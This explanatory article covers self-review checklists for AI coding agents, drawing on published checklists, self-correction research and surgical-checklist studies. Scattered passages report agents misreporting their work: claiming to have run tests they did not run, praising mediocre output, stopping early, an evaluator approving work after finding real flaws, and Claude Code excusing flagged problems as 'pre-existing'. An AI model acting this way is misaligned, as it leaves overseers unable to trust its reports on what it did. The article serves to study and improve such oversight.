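# Self-review checklists for AI agents: how they work and how far they can be relied on

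## What it means for an agent to review its own work before release

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to work in repeated steps. It reads and edits files, runs commands, reads the results and continues. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and instructions and controls when the work counts as finished. Agents write code, posts, emails and reports, and the people who run them often tell them to check this work before release, the step that puts it beyond the agent's own workspace. Self-review is a check of work by the same model that produced it. A self-review checklist is a written list of questions that the agent must answer about its own work before release, such as whether the tests pass or whether a file contains a password.

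In an independent review, a separate instance of the model, or another model, checks the work and sends its findings back to the author. Self-review and independent review are not sharply separate. For example, a fresh session, meaning a new conversation with the same model that doesn't include the history of the work, has the same training as the author but lacks the reasoning that led to the work.

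### From first edit to release

Suppose a team asks an agent to fix a web application that logs users out too early. The agent finds the file that sets the session length, edits it and runs the project's tests. It then looks at the diff, which lists the lines added and removed. With Git, the most widely used program for tracking versions, it records the change as a commit, an entry in the history of the repository (the project's store of files). The work stays on one machine until a push copies the commit to a shared server. A pull request is a proposal to include the change in the project, and a merge adds it to the main version.

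An agent's work can be checked at several points. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into four layers: instructions at the start, reminders during the work, a completion gate that reopens the work when the agent tries to finish, and a review by a separate critic before acceptance. The agent checks its own work in all but the last. Developers can also add a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point. For example, a hook that runs before a commit can block the commit.

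Products check an agent's work at different stages, and the timing has changed. In September 2025, GitHub's coding agent opened a draft pull request, made its changes in the background and then asked a person for review, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request* (2025). Unchecked work could therefore already be on the shared server. In a later post, GitHub says the agent reviews its own code changes, revises them, scans for leaked secrets and vulnerable dependencies, and only then opens the pull request. The command described in Anthropic's *Code Review* examines commits that the developer has not yet pushed, using a context window separate from the working conversation. Anthropic's hosted service runs later, on the pull request, and its findings do not block a merge by default.

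*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product with about a million lines of code, none of them written by hand. The team instructs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review its own changes locally, request reviews from other agents, respond to the comments and repeat until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own.

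Release matters because it limits what an agent can take back. Before a push, the agent can amend the last commit, reorder several or drop one, and nobody else has a copy. After a push, Git's *Rewriting History* advises that "you should consider pushed work as final" unless there is good reason to change it. A pushed password is especially hard to take back. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that cleaning up the history does not affect copies other people have already made, and that the old commit may remain accessible through cached pages and pull requests. The first step is therefore to revoke or replace the password so that the leaked one no longer works, but an agent cannot do the same for a customer's home address.

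A post or an email has a shorter path to release, with only a draft and a check before it is sent. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a writer who drafts "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, notices the tone and rewrites the request politely. The message is private only while it is a draft. After sending it, the writer can apologise or correct it but can't stop the recipient from reading the original.

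Many faults can be fixed after release. Lopopolo's team keeps few blocking checks before a merge, reasoning that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", though he adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project where changes come more slowly. That reasoning works for a misaligned button, which the next change can fix, but not for a leaked secret or a false accusation, where most of the harm happens on release.

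### The case for and against

One argument for self-review is that checking work is often easier than producing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a finished one takes a minute. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that producing a chain of deduction requires a model to discover a whole coherent sequence, while verifying one only requires checking whether the proposed sequence is valid. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects the same asymmetry to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the P versus NP question in computer science, which concerns the difference between finding solutions and checking them.

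Some evidence from mathematics suggests that a model can judge solutions better than it can write them. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models of 2025 wrote 200 solutions to olympiad problems, and experts graded each step. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. When it judged whole solutions from all three models, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, where guessing would give 50%. But the weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct, and *The Future of Facts* also cites work in which models were better at producing answers than at verifying them. Unlike a sudoku, a request such as "make the login less annoying" doesn't come with rules, so a check against it is only as good as the checker's reading of it.

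An agent reviewing its own work has an advantage over a fresh reviewer because its conversation holds the request, the constraints that came up along the way and the failed attempts. Lopopolo observes that whatever an agent cannot reach in its context effectively does not exist for it, and a fresh reviewer lacks anything that nobody wrote down.

A self-review also needs no second person and may take only one more pass over the diff. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company grew by 200% in a year, that human review became a bottleneck, and that customers said many pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. Anthropic's hosted service checks more thoroughly by sending several agents over each pull request, but a review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. In October 2026 three members of the Claude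 Code team, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, wrote that Claude reviews and fixes most changes at least once before a person looks, and that this catches most routine mistakes, though they were judging their own process.

However, an agent reviewing its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Suppose the session length in the example is in milliseconds and the agent's edit treats it as seconds. If the agent writes a test on the same assumption, the test passes, and the agent then confirms on the checklist that the change does what the task required. Knowing the intention behind a change is the author's main advantage in review, but it hinders the review when that knowledge is wrong.

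*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) offers a partial test of this. It compares models that write their own specification (a precise statement of what the program must do) with models that receive a curated one. In both cases, the model must write code and a machine-checkable proof that the code meets the specification. Strong models such as Claude Sonnet 5 succeed consistently when the specification is reliable, and better code repair cannot fully close the gap between the two conditions. The paper warns against reading the gap as a count of specification errors, because a supplied specification also gives the model more information and changes what it has to prove. Wrong specifications also don't always come from misunderstanding the problem. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well agents write formal specifications, reports that gpt5.3-codex could solve 153 (82%) of 187 problems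 with a failed specification when asked to write ordinary code instead. A second look by the same model seems more likely to help when the model can solve the problem but has written the specification incorrectly.

An agent reviewing its own work may also have an incentive to call it finished. If training rewarded completed tasks, it will have pushed the model towards declaring completion, and finding a fault delays that. An engineer at Anthropic, writing about harnesses for long-running applications, found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently even when a person would have called it mediocre. Some models also wrapped up early as they approached what they believed was their context limit, though Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this. Adding a separate evaluator was not enough by itself, because in early runs it identified real problems and then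 convinced itself to approve the work anyway. Several rounds of changes to its prompt made it stricter, which was far easier than making an agent critical of its own work. Researchers have since measured a likely contributor to this leniency called self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

These arguments apply more to some faults than others. An agent that has misread its task can usually still spot a password or a forgotten debugging line, because that takes hardly any understanding of the task, but it can't reliably check whether it built the right thing.

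### Early results, 2023

Early research on models that criticise their own drafts was encouraging. Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, uses separate prompts to have one model write a draft, give specific feedback on it and revise it accordingly, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), results improved by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's success at speeding up programs rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Mathematics scores barely changed. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures. Nearly all came from feedback that misplaced the error or suggested an unsuitable fix, and only 6% came from poor execution of good feedback.

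Seven months later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that self-correction without outside feedback made reasoning worse. On school-level word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, and asking it to look again often led it to change a correct answer. The paper attributed earlier successes to flaws in the experiments. Some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. In one Self-Refine task, the text had to contain every word on a list, but the first prompt had not clearly said so. With that instruction added, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, compared with the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reached after revision. A round of self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. Huang and colleagues recommended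 feedback from outside the model, such as the result of running code.

Both papers studied models of that time. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the answers of newer models for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Another round of self-checking helped the newer models very little, perhaps because they had already checked their work while solving. Developers can also train models to check their own work. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions solved problems about as well as models trained to produce solutions. A coding agent that runs its tests is also in a different situation from the one Huang and colleagues studied, since test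 results are the kind of outside feedback they recommended.

### The four outcomes of a review

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into three abilities: noticing that there is an error, locating it and correcting it. A review that checks whether there is an error has four possible outcomes. *Verus-SpecGym* gives figures for these outcomes from a test in which gpt5.3-codex judged 527 formal specifications, with the benchmark's test cases as a proxy for whether each specification was correct.

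| | Work is faulty | Work is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Review reports a fault | Fault caught: 142 | False alarm: 26 |
| Review reports no fault | Fault missed: 49 | Correct pass: 310 |

The usual measures are fractions of these counts:

- The detection rate is the share of faulty work that the review reports as faulty: caught / (caught + missed) = 142/191, or 74%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that the review reports as faulty: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = 26/336, or 8%.
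- The precision of the reports is the share of reported faults that are real: caught / (caught + false alarms) = 142/168, or 85%.
- The remaining fault rate is the share of passed work that is faulty all the same: missed / (missed + correct passes) = 49/359, or 14%.

The first two figures describe the reviewer, while the last two also depend on how much of the work was faulty to begin with, which here was 36%. If the same reviewer checked 1,000 changes of which only 50 were faulty, it would catch about 37 of them and raise about 74 false alarms, so two in three of its reports would be wrong. About 1.4% of the changes it passed would be faulty, compared with 5% before the review.

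A single accuracy figure may not show that a reviewer approves nearly everything. Pandit and colleagues therefore report both balanced accuracy, which is the ordinary average of a judge's success rates on correct and faulty steps, and the harmonic mean of those rates, which drops sharply when either is low. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% and a harmonic mean of 25%, which together imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the faulty ones.

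Papers on verification often reverse the labels. Lu and colleagues call a solution "positive" when the verifier accepts it, so their false positive rate is the share of faulty solutions that get through, or one minus the detection rate. Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. For the specifications above, that is 310/359 minus 336/527, a gain of about 23 percentage points. A system would approach this improvement if it discarded each rejected solution and generated new ones until the verifier accepted one.

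All of these measures depend on the review having taken place, but an agent can claim to have run a test or opened a file when it did not. Such a claim is an overclaim, and only comparing it with the record of the agent's actions will expose it.

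## What the checklists ask, and whether a list improves a review

Several developers have published the checklists their agents work through before release. The lists show which faults an agent must look for and which it could miss even if it answers every question honestly.

### Four published checklists

gptme is an open-source agent that runs in a terminal. gptme's *Pre-Landing Self-Review* tells the agent to go through a list before it commits a change of more than 100 lines, a change to more than five files, or any change to core infrastructure. Some vaguer signals also call for a review, such as work on a top-priority issue, a new public interface or uncertainty about edge cases. For a quick check, the agent runs two commands. One counts the changed lines and files, and the other searches the names of the changed files for "core", "main" or "critical".

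The list has 15 questions in five groups:

- Edge cases: does the code handle empty inputs, has the agent tested boundary conditions, and has it considered concurrent access (two processes using the same data at once)?
- Error paths: does the code catch exceptions appropriately, are the error messages helpful, and does the program fail gracefully?
- Test coverage: do tests cover the critical paths and the edge cases, and do they actually run and pass?
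- Documentation: are the comments accurate, does the README file need an update, and has the agent recorded the changes in its journal?
- Code quality: are the names clear and consistent, is the code free of obvious "smells" (patterns that often point to a deeper problem), and does it follow the project's existing patterns?

The agent may skip the review for a "trivial change" of at most 50 lines and three files, for changes that affect only documentation or only tests, for simple bug fixes of limited scope, and for refactoring that leaves the logic unchanged. A 70-line change to two files is too small to require a review but too large to count as trivial. A ten-line change to core storage code meets both the condition for requiring a review and the exemption for trivial changes, and gptme doesn't specify which rule takes precedence. gptme credits the list with preventing edge-case bugs,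 missing tests and stale documentation, but offers no measurements.

The *Pre-Landing Review Checklist* that the investor Garry Tan publishes in his GitHub repository garrytan/gstack is much more specific. The agent goes over the diff twice. The critical categories are database safety, race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations), language model output that the program stores without checking, and new status values that other parts of the program don't handle. Ten less severe categories follow, including unused variables and missing tests. Many items seem to record past mistakes. One is about a report that runs at 8 a.m. and looks up "today", so it covers eight hours instead of a full day.

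In Tan's earlier version, only critical findings could block a release. By version 0.8.3, the agent had to act on every finding by fixing it or asking the user. To reduce false alarms, Tan also lists nine kinds of comment that the agent must not make, including complaints about harmless redundancy and about problems that the same diff already fixes. gstack's *Pre-Landing PR Review*, the instructions for running this review, targets structural problems "that tests don't catch".

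Nous Research's *Requesting Code Review* is a set of instructions for the company's Hermes Agent. Its core principle is that "No agent should verify its own work", yet it includes a self-review as a quick scan before a separate reviewer takes over. The agent first searches the added lines for patterns that suggest insecure code, then runs the tests and compares the failures with those that existed before its change. It then checks eight items:

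- no hardcoded secrets, API keys or credentials
- validation of input from users
- database queries that pass user data as separate parameters
- validation of file paths
- error handling for external calls
- no leftover debug printing
- no commented-out code
- tests for new code

The reviewer then receives only the diff and the results of the pattern search. The change fails if the reviewer reports even one security concern or logic error, or if the software cannot parse the reply.

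The pre-commit checklist in software architect Chris Richardson's *GenAI-based development platform* relies almost entirely on tools. It requires the agent to run a dead-code detector, a style checker, a type checker, a shell-script checker and the code-health service CodeScene, and to verify that tests cover the changed code. Every modified file must score 10 in CodeScene. If any check fails, the agent must stop and fix the problem before committing.

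### What settles an item

An agent can answer some of the questions on these checklists by running a command and others by reading the diff, but a few depend on what someone wanted the change to do.

| What settles the item | Example | How the answer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A command's output | Do the tests run and pass? (gptme) | The agent never ran the command, or the tool doesn't look for the fault |
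| A reading of the code | Do database queries use parameters? (Nous Research) | The agent overlooks the fault, or the fault lies outside the diff |
| A judgement about intent | Does the code contradict its intent? (Nous Research, for the separate reviewer) | The reviewer doesn't know the intent or has misread it |

Only one of gptme's 15 questions, whether the tests run and pass, can be answered just by running a command. Nearly all of Richardson's checks can be, but he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often tried to justify leaving the problems that CodeScene reported, for example by calling them "pre-existing". He therefore repeats most of the checklist in a hook, which blocks the commit if it finds problems, even if the agent disagrees. He leaves the dead-code detector out of the hook because some of the code it reports may still be in use, so someone has to interpret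 its output.

A checklist can also require the output itself as part of the answer. *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, includes a set of required checks for which the model must quote a command's output or a numbered line of code. If a quotation is missing or paraphrased, the whole verdict is invalid. In one check, the model must use a specified Git command to find out whether a piece of faulty code already existed at a certain point in the project's history. If no commit introduced the fault because the code was always there, the model has to say so and quote a search that shows it. An empty answer is therefore harder to give than a tick in a box, and a later reader can compare the quotation with the record.

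Items that depend on reading need careful wording. An agent can truthfully answer yes to "Concurrent access considered?" after a moment's thought, regardless of what the code does. "What happens if two requests run this function at the same time?" would at least require an answer about the code. The scope of the reading also matters. When a change introduces a new status value, Tan's list requires the agent to open every file that uses the existing values, because a missing case elsewhere in the program does not appear in the diff. The Hermes instructions instead narrow the reading for large changes. If a diff is longer than 15,000 characters, the agent splits it by file and reviews each file separately, which probably makes a mismatch between two files harder to notice.

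None of the four self-review lists has an item on whether the change does what the user asked for. The Hermes reviewer must fail code that "contradicts intent", but it sees only the diff and the search results, so it has to guess the intent from names and comments. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) starts its self-review with this check. After an agent submits a fix, a prompt tells it to assume that the fix is wrong, restate the issue with exact inputs and expected outputs, and derive the correct result from the issue's text before looking at what the code returns. According to the prompt, wrong fixes most often survive review when the reviewer infers the expected answer from the current code.

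That warning applies to the session-length fix described earlier, in which the agent mistakes milliseconds for seconds and then writes a test on the same assumption. If the agent first works out that a user who logs in at noon should still have a session at half past twelve, a test of that case can fail and expose the mistake. Working this out doesn't help if the agent has misread the request.

### An access token in a log file

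Suppose the same agent wants to see when sessions expire, so it adds a line that records each renewal in a log file. The line includes the user's access token, the string that a browser sends to prove that the user has logged in:

`logger.info("Session renewed with token %s", access_token)`

Anyone who can read the log can now copy a user's token and act as that user until the token expires. The whole change is 12 lines in `session.py`.

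Under gptme's rules, the agent may skip the review because the change is well below 50 lines and is a simple bug fix. The quick check looks for "core", "main" or "critical" in the file's name and finds none of them, although session handling is arguably core infrastructure. If the agent goes through the list anyway, it will find no mention of secrets in the 15 questions. The question about code smells could cover the problem, but only if the agent already considers a logged token a smell.

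Nous Research requires a review after any feature or bug fix, whatever its size, and the first item on its list forbids hardcoded secrets, meaning secrets typed into the source code. The new log line contains only the name of a variable, which the program replaces with the real token when it runs, so an agent that takes the item literally can tick it. The pattern search also misses the line, because it looks for a name such as "password" or "token" followed by an equals sign and a quoted string of at least six characters. It would also miss a real password in a settings file that uses a colon instead of an equals sign. Secret scanners search the text of the commit too, and the token's value never appears there.

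The Hermes item on debug printing would catch the line only if the agent regarded it as leftover debugging code, not as logging to keep. Tan's list covers two related problems, log messages that report actions that never happened and comparisons of secrets that leak information through their timing, but not secrets in logs. A capable model may well notice the problem without help from a list, since its training data includes plenty of advice against logging tokens.

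A size trigger makes sense for some of gptme's questions, since a longer change has more edge cases to get wrong. But the harm from a leak has little to do with the number of lines, so a better trigger for leaks would depend on what the change touches, such as logging, credentials, permissions or data that leaves the machine. Nous Research's exemption for "pure config tweaks" is also risky, because people often keep passwords in configuration files. A pattern search takes about a second, so there is hardly any reason to exempt a change from it.

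gptme's line count also depends on how the agent commits. The command compares the current files with the main branch, the main line of the project's history, so several small commits on a separate branch add up. An agent that commits straight to the main branch starts again from zero each time.

The item can also be worded more broadly, to cover more than one form of leak. It could require the agent to list every value that the change writes to a log, an error message, a file or a network request, and to state whether each could be a password, a token or personal data. The agent would then have to write down `access_token` and classify it. However, somebody had to think of logs before writing that item, and the next fault may be one that nobody has thought of.

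A catch-all question can help catch faults that nobody listed. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 artificial cloud systems with planted security weaknesses and had models judge whether reports on them were correct and complete. One checklist included an open item on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system's inventory. With this list, the judge failed every report that omitted a weakness the list's author didn't know about. A model that revised the list deleted the open item as too vague, and the judge then caught only between 8% and 25% of these reports. There were at most 12 such reports, and the judge had an inventory of the system to compare them with. An agent that asks itself whether anything else is wrong with a diff has no such inventory, so its catch-all question is likely to work less well.

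### Whether a list makes a judge more accurate

The same experiments give the clearest evidence on what a list adds. In one test, the judges assessed 24 correct reports and 48 flawed ones. Without a list, they passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports that left out a planted weakness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all of these, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. With six hand-written items for each system, Sonnet caught all 48 flawed reports and still passed 96% of the correct ones. The share of flaws caught rose from 52% with two items to 74% with four and 100% with six, with no increase in false alarms. This is close to a best case, because whoever wrote the items knew which weaknesses were in each system.

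A model-written list of 12 items also caught every flaw, but it passed only 4% of the correct reports. Most of the false alarms came from items that required things that weren't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Using a different judge model, or presenting the items as a paragraph instead of a list, changed these figures by only a few points. On this task, the content of the items mattered far more than the format.

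Longer lists also reject more correct work when every item must pass. If each of n items wrongly fails a share p of correct work, and the errors are independent, the share of correct work that passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Asgari and colleagues give the example of ten items that each wrongly fail 5% of correct work. Each item looks reasonable on its own, but together they pass only about 60% of correct work. With gptme's 15 questions and the same error rate, only 46% of correct changes would get through without an objection. For one model-written list, allowing one failed item raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to 69%. That rule would be unsafe for an item about passwords, which is a reason to separate the items that can block a release from those that can't.

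Generic items did worse on human-labelled responses based on source documents. Without a list, a judge passed 81% of the faithful responses and caught 88% of those with made-up content. With ten general questions about faithfulness, it caught 95% but passed only 41% of the faithful ones. Under several questions, a response failed if it drew conclusions slightly beyond the source, which the human annotators had accepted. When the judge read the same ten criteria as one paragraph instead of a list, it passed 75% of the faithful responses, apparently because a single borderline point no longer decided the verdict.

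When Asgari and colleagues let an agent revise its own checklist over time, the model moved the list towards its own standard for a good report. After it revised the hand-written items, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across the experiments, the models deleted 186 items, of which 78 had caught a flaw that no other item caught and only 2 had contributed to false alarms. A safer procedure is to test each revision against examples that people have labelled and to protect the items that came from those labels. This kept 9 of 10 lists within 5 percentage points of their original quality.

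Splitting a review into small questions can also point the reviewer at the wrong text. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Xinran Zhang (2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and compared several ways of checking the candidate. One was to split the candidate into separate claims and look for each in the reference. Another was to split the reference and check that the candidate covered every part. A third was to judge the whole answer against a short rubric.

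For questions with several correct answers, the incomplete candidates contained only half of the reference. Judges that split the candidate into claims often missed the omission because every claim they checked was true. GPT-4.1 identified 16% of the incomplete answers this way and 87% when it split the reference instead. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 56% and 95%. The short rubric was also more accurate overall than splitting the candidate, and it used fewer tokens. When the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the candidate worked at least as well as the rubric for all four judges.

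An agent that reviews its diff piece by piece does the equivalent of splitting the candidate. It can find a wrong line this way but not a missing feature, which has no line in the diff. To find omissions, it would have to list the requirements in the request and look for the code that meets each one. Zhang created the incomplete answers by cutting the reference in half, which suits a method that looks for missing parts. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand under a looser standard, splitting the candidate did slightly better than the rubric. How much a missing detail matters depends on the task, so a checklist has to specify this before a judge can apply it.

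Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, studied checklists that a model writes for each task. They had GPT-4o generate checklists in six ways, had eight models judge answers with and without them, and measured how closely the models agreed with human judges. In one task the models chose the better of two answers, and in the other they scored a single answer from 1 to 5.

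In comparisons of two answers, six of the eight models agreed least with people when they had no checklist. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only where ten repeated judgements had disagreed. In comparisons, this made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of model and checklist type, but it made no significant difference in any of them when the models gave single scores. No method of writing the checklists was consistently best.

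They then removed items one at a time, using the smallest model as the judge. In the lists that had lowered agreement with people, about 40% of the items lowered it individually, though usually by little. More than 85% of a manually inspected sample of these items were usable, and many of those matched criteria that people had written themselves. The human scores may therefore be part of the problem, since the expert raters in the scoring task agreed with one another only moderately. All the judges were models from 2024 or early 2025, so the effect sizes may be out of date. The finding that a reasonable-looking item can make a judgement worse fits the later results of Asgari and colleagues.

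### Whether a list helps a model revise

These experiments concern judging, but an agent also has to fix what it finds. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both together on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most, models drafted the items from a reference answer, and the researchers reviewed and revised them. Subject experts judged 96% of a sample of 854 items appropriate.

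A model answers the problem and can then revise its answer up to four times. GPT-4.1 checks each version against the checklist, and an answer succeeds only if it satisfies every item. In self-refinement, the model receives no feedback and decides whether to continue. In guided refinement, it is told which items its last answer failed. Lee and colleagues also tested two models in an intermediate condition, where the model saw the full checklist but was not told which items it had failed.

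| Success rate (%) | First answer | Revised without feedback | Revised with the checklist | Revised after learning which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | not tested | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | not tested | 79.0 |

Without feedback, none of the 34 models improved by more than 2.6 percentage points, and many got slightly worse. Most stopped revising after three or four turns, although their answers still failed some items. Some models improved more in individual subjects, such as law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

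The large gains in the other columns suggest that the models could fix many of the faults but hadn't identified them. When Lee and colleagues told models about only half of the items, the models fixed most of those and made little progress on the rest. A self-review checklist can likewise be expected to direct the agent's effort to the listed faults and do little for the others.

The condition in which the model sees the checklist is the closest to an agent reviewing its own work. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 75.8%. There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain in practice. The same list was used for both revising and grading, which is like giving a student the marking scheme. The items were also drafted from a reference answer, so they may give away part of the solution, whereas a general list such as gptme's contains no such hints.

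The first answer also came from a model that had not seen the criteria. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw in earlier work on self-correction, where leaving a requirement out of the first prompt made the later revision look more useful than it was. Lee and colleagues did not report how well the models would have done if given the checklist from the start. Some of the gain may have come from learning the requirements, whether the model saw them before or after writing.

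### What happened with surgical checklists

Surgeons used safety checklists before AI agents did. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced a 19-item World Health Organization checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The hospitals were in cities ranging from Toronto and London to Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. The surgical team goes through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics within an hour before the incision and counting the sponges. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

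Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist soon afterwards. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before 101 hospitals introduced a checklist with the three months after, covering more than 200,000 operations in total. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds, but not with the near-halving in the earlier study.

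One explanation is that the Ontario hospitals didn't actually use the list, although almost all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health discussed the result in an editorial, and The Hospitalist published his remarks in *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, staff fully completed the list in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Death rates there fell only among patients with a complete list, though staff may have been more likely to skip items in emergencies, when patients were already in more danger. The same explanation applies to agents, which can also tick an item without doing the check.

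The pilot hospitals also changed how their teams worked. Team members had to introduce themselves by name, discuss the risks before the operation and talk through concerns at the end. Local leaders ran the programme, and some hospitals moved the antibiotics from the ward to the operating room. Ontario's ministry required no formal team training, although most hospitals ran some kind of educational programme. An agent that works through a list alone doesn't get the benefits of better conversation, because no one else is there to contradict it. An independent review might provide some of them.

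Results from individual hospitals suggest that the listed steps explain only some of the improvement. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another, 94% of patients were already receiving all six of the safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked. That figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something else must have helped, perhaps the briefings, the knowledge that researchers were watching, or chance.

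The first of these hospitals had an important step that staff often left out, and a reminder could fix that. Critics of the checklist pointed out that many of its items had long been standard practice in North America, where a reminder could add less. The same probably applies to agents. Lu and colleagues found that newer models already check much of their reasoning as they work. An item about something the model always does will only take up time. An item is more useful if it names a step that the agent can do but tends to omit. A developer can find such steps by reviewing the faults in the agent's past work.

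The early results may also have exaggerated the benefit. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues answered critics who blamed poor implementation, half-hearted staff or too short a study period, noting that few of them had considered that the checklist itself might do little. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes over that time could have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this problem, but they had no control group. Urbach and colleagues wanted randomised trials, in which chance decides who uses the list.

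Before-and-after comparisons are even less reliable for agents, because a team may switch to a new model in the same month it adds a checklist. Comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones can also mislead, because under a trigger like gptme's the reviewed changes are mostly the large ones, which probably contain more faults to begin with. A useful list could therefore appear to do harm. But a randomised trial is much easier with agents than with patients, because a developer can give the same model the same task many times, with and without the list, and count the faults in the results.

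## When the check runs, and what it adds to finished work

In an experiment on the timing of checks, Zhang and colleagues gave seven coding models the same tasks several times, with and without a check, and counted how many tasks the models solved. They compared 17 designs across the four layers mentioned earlier.

### Four ways to bring about a check

When the model calls a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. One such round is called a turn. Each message has a role. System messages contain the developer's standing instructions, and user messages contain requests.

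A standing instruction is in the conversation from the first turn. In Claude Code, developers can put it in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the conversation. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* suggests the line "Run the tests before reporting a task complete, and show the output." Zhang and colleagues used a longer version, telling the agent to run what it had changed the way a user would, read the real output and fix anything wrong. They added that rereading the code without spotting a problem is not evidence. Nothing is triggered when the agent finishes, so it can stop without having followed an instruction it may have read a hundred turns earlier.

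A reminder arrives during the work. Suppose the agent in the earlier example has just edited the file that sets the session length. The harness reports that the edit succeeded and adds a note that the agent has made edits since it last ran anything and should now run the changed code. The agent reads both before choosing its next step. Some designs sent this note after every edit, and another sent it every third turn after the first edit, up to four times per run. In Claude Code, a developer can set a script to run after each successful file edit, according to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*. Agents seldom check their work without a prompt. On one of the two benchmarks, they ran a recognisable checking command after only 6% to 14% of their editing turns before they edited again or finished.

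A completion gate acts when the agent tries to stop. The harness treats a reply without a tool call as a sign that the agent has finished, and the gate responds with another message. The agent still has the whole history in front of it, including its own announcement that the task is done. It does some more work, or none, and the harness accepts its next attempt to stop. The message took one of four forms:

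- reread every change and look for mistakes
- run the changed code and read the output
- a similar request to run the code, worded as if the user had written it
- a rejection, which stated that an automated verification pass had found the task incomplete

In the last case, no verification pass had taken place, and the agent received the same rejection whether its work was right or wrong. Two designs could also send their message early, once the agent had used 80% of its time, to leave time for repairs.

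The critic works in a separate conversation. It receives its instructions, the task, the diff and, in some designs, the author's trajectory (the record of the author's reasoning, messages and actions). It can run commands in the author's sandbox (the isolated computer where the work was done) but must not change the work. It first writes a checklist of the task's requirements, each weighted from 1 to 3. It then tests every item by running something and returns a verdict with the evidence. If the critic approves, the work is finished. Otherwise, the author gets a list of the unmet requirements, revises the work and resubmits it, and the harness accepts that version without a second review.

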